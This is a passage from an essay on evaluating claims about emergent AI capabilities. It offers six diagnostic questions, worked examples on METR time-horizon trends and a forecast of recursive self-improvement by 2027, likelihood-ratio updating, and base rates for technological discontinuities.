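The 2012 paper's classification of claims may be its most useful part for judging emergence. Armstrong and Sotala separate dated forecasts from scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans, and claims about obstacles or the field as a whole. The distinction affects how a claim is scored. Moravec's 1974 forecast assumed a government project on the scale of Apollo, so it did not fail when no government paid for one.

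They also distinguish grind, which is progress through money and hard work, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of a problem where nobody could predict the solution date was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012. Someone who appeals to scale is claiming that only grind remains, so they need evidence that no new idea is required.

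Even careful criteria can mislead a forecaster. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, came from leading experts with a well-organised plan. Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965, was a philosopher with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible reader of the time should have trusted the proposal more than Dreyfus, and would have been wrong to do so. Dreyfus also overreached, by suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit.

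### Six questions to ask

These questions put the cheapest checks first. A claim that fails the first one isn't ready for the others.

1. What exactly will appear? The answer should name a task, a success rate and a date or scale, so that two people who disagree about intelligence could still agree on the result.
2. Does it already show in weaker form at small scale? Fine-tuning or many repeated attempts may reveal it.
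3. Over what range did anyone measure the trend, and how far does the forecast extend it? Factors are a better measure than years. A curve that covers a factor of 10,000 and needs extending by 10 is safer than the reverse.
4. Does the score hide partial progress? All-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a leap. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no measure of AI capability has even units, as a thermometer does, so a big jump in a score need not be a big jump in ability.
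5. What else must change besides scale? Candidates include new data, a training method, tools, money and permission to use the system. If three changes are necessary and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 34 per cent.
6. What result would count against the claim? The forecaster should write it down before the result is known.

### A claim with a measured trend

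Suppose someone forecasts that a public model will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about a working month, by the end of September 2027. The ability is clearly defined, because METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), set the success rate at 50 per cent and timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. A weaker form of the ability already exists, since METR has measured a horizon of up to 27 hours.

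Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 took nearly five doublings. Reaching 167 hours would take another 2.6, which is a fairly short extension. But the measurements get less reliable as tasks get longer, because paying people to spend a month on each one is expensive. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the tasks added in November as estimates.

The horizon summarises many tasks, so it should hide less progress than a single pass-or-fail test, but its units are uneven and the tasks are mostly in software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the human workforce. That is a different claim, and a forecaster would have to apply the six questions to it separately.

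The fifth question is the hardest for this forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold without a much larger budget, but one that uses half can at most double it. The pace had not slowed by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

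A good test would distinguish the fast trend from the slow one. Ten months after METR's November update, doubling every 3.6 months would give a time horizon of about 185 hours, while doubling every seven months would give about 73. A result near 73 hours would count strongly against the forecast and for a return to the older seven-month pace.

### A claim without a measured trend

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that by a "naive extrapolation" full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, might be less than a year away. He started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By his account, METR judged that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times,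 and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

This claim names a mechanism, so it is more than a bare appeal to emergence. The meaning of "full" is much less clear. It could mean that no human researchers are needed, or that progress is ten times as fast, and these might happen years apart. A weaker form probably exists already, since AI does some of the research.

The main gap in the evidence concerns the third question. METR estimated the speed-up for only one period, which is not enough to show how the speed-up is changing. If it grew from 1 to 2 in a year, adding the same amount again would give 3 next year, doubling again would give 4, and a process that feeds on itself could give far more. The evidence does not favour any of these. Outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even METR saw several plausible interpretations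 of much of that material.

A claim that progress is "twice as fast" also depends partly on the capability index used to measure it. If the index's units are uneven, gaining twice as many points a year need not mean twice the progress.

Besides more computing, the claim depends on AI becoming good at parts of research that are hard to check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where reinforcement learning is difficult to apply because success is slow to confirm. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at today's speed, research could go at most five times as fast, however quickly machines did the rest. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is some evidence against such a limit, though a bottleneck may become visible only after the rest of the work has sped up.

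Mowshowitz wrote "may be", so a year without full self-improvement would not refute the claim. The claim would be testable if it predicted a speed-up of at least 4 in a second METR assessment in October 2027. An estimate below 3 would then count against it.

### Turning the answers into a probability

The answers can adjust a starting probability, called a prior. The likelihood ratio measures how much they should move it:

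likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The table of sixteen cases supports a ratio above 1 for a good trend, but no particular number. Five of the eight correct predictions had a systematic trend and none of the seven wrong ones did, which gives an infinite ratio. Adding Kurzweil's computer prediction, which failed despite having such a trend, lowers the ratio to 5. If the table is missing two more such failures, the ratio falls to about 2.

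Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the 167-hour claim a prior of 30 per cent before considering the trend, and judges that evidence like METR's is four times as likely if the claim is true. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which is a probability of 63 per cent. Another forecaster with the same prior could reasonably judge the evidence only twice as likely, which would give 46 per cent and make the claim probably false.

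If the prior for full self-improvement within a year is 10 per cent and the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the updated probability is 14 per cent. Halving the ratio to 0.75 gives 8 per cent, so the same evidence counts slightly against the claim. When the evidence is this weak, the result depends almost entirely on the prior, and the forecaster should spend most of their effort defending it.

Two mistakes can make such calculations worse than a guess. One is to use the trend to choose the prior and then count it again in the ratio. The other is to treat the six answers as independent, when a clear definition, a smooth trend and a good score often come from the same benchmark. If each answer had a ratio of 2, a forecaster who made this mistake would multiply them to get 64, which would raise a 10 per cent prior to 88 per cent.

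### Forecasting level, date and surprise separately

A forecaster can predict the score on a fixed date (a forecast of level) or the date when a model will reach a fixed score (a forecast of date). For the time horizon, the slower trend gives 73 hours in September 2027 and reaches a working month in about June 2028. The faster trend gives 185 hours in September 2027 and reaches a working month at about that time. If the task that matters needs twice the horizon, the predicted date moves later by only one doubling time. A forecast of date should also leave some probability that models never reach the score, at least by this route.

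A forecaster needs to measure surprise separately from a trend's average pace, because a jump can occur even when that pace is easy to forecast. One way is to write down ranges in advance and count how often results fall outside them. If the forecaster's 90 per cent ranges are well judged, this should happen about one time in ten.

A forecaster can roughly check predictions of larger jumps against the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 units has been rising by 2 a year and reaches 800 five years later, a hundred years of progress has arrived in five, which is a jump of 95 years. Of 38 technological trends, 32 per cent had at least one clear jump of a hundred years or more, but only 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps. The researchers chose trends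 that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these percentages are closer to upper limits.

The base rate of jumps depends heavily on whether it is measured per data point or per category of technology. At 1.4 per cent per data point, the chance of at least one jump in the next twenty points is about 25 per cent, if the points are independent. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* got 42 per cent from another list, but that was for whole categories, some as broad as robotics. A forecaster who wants to know about the next model should start from the rate per data point.

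These rates also exclude most AI advances that would surprise people. The image-recognition network of 2012 astonished its field, but AI Impacts did not count it as a jump of even ten years' progress. Time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would multiply them by ten billion. A one-year jump would be enough to upset a company's safety plans, and nobody has a good base rate for jumps of that size.

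AI Impacts discusses one of the arguments for expecting a larger jump near human-level AI, which is that a small biological difference from other hominids made humans vastly more successful. This is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but evolution was not selecting for technology, so the earlier steps may have gone unrewarded and unnoticed.

A forecaster can sometimes predict a jump in one measure by tracking the measures it depends on. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Someone who tracked their range and speed as well as the record could have predicted the jump. Similarly, a forecaster can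 track how reliably a language model completes each step of a long task before it can complete the whole task.
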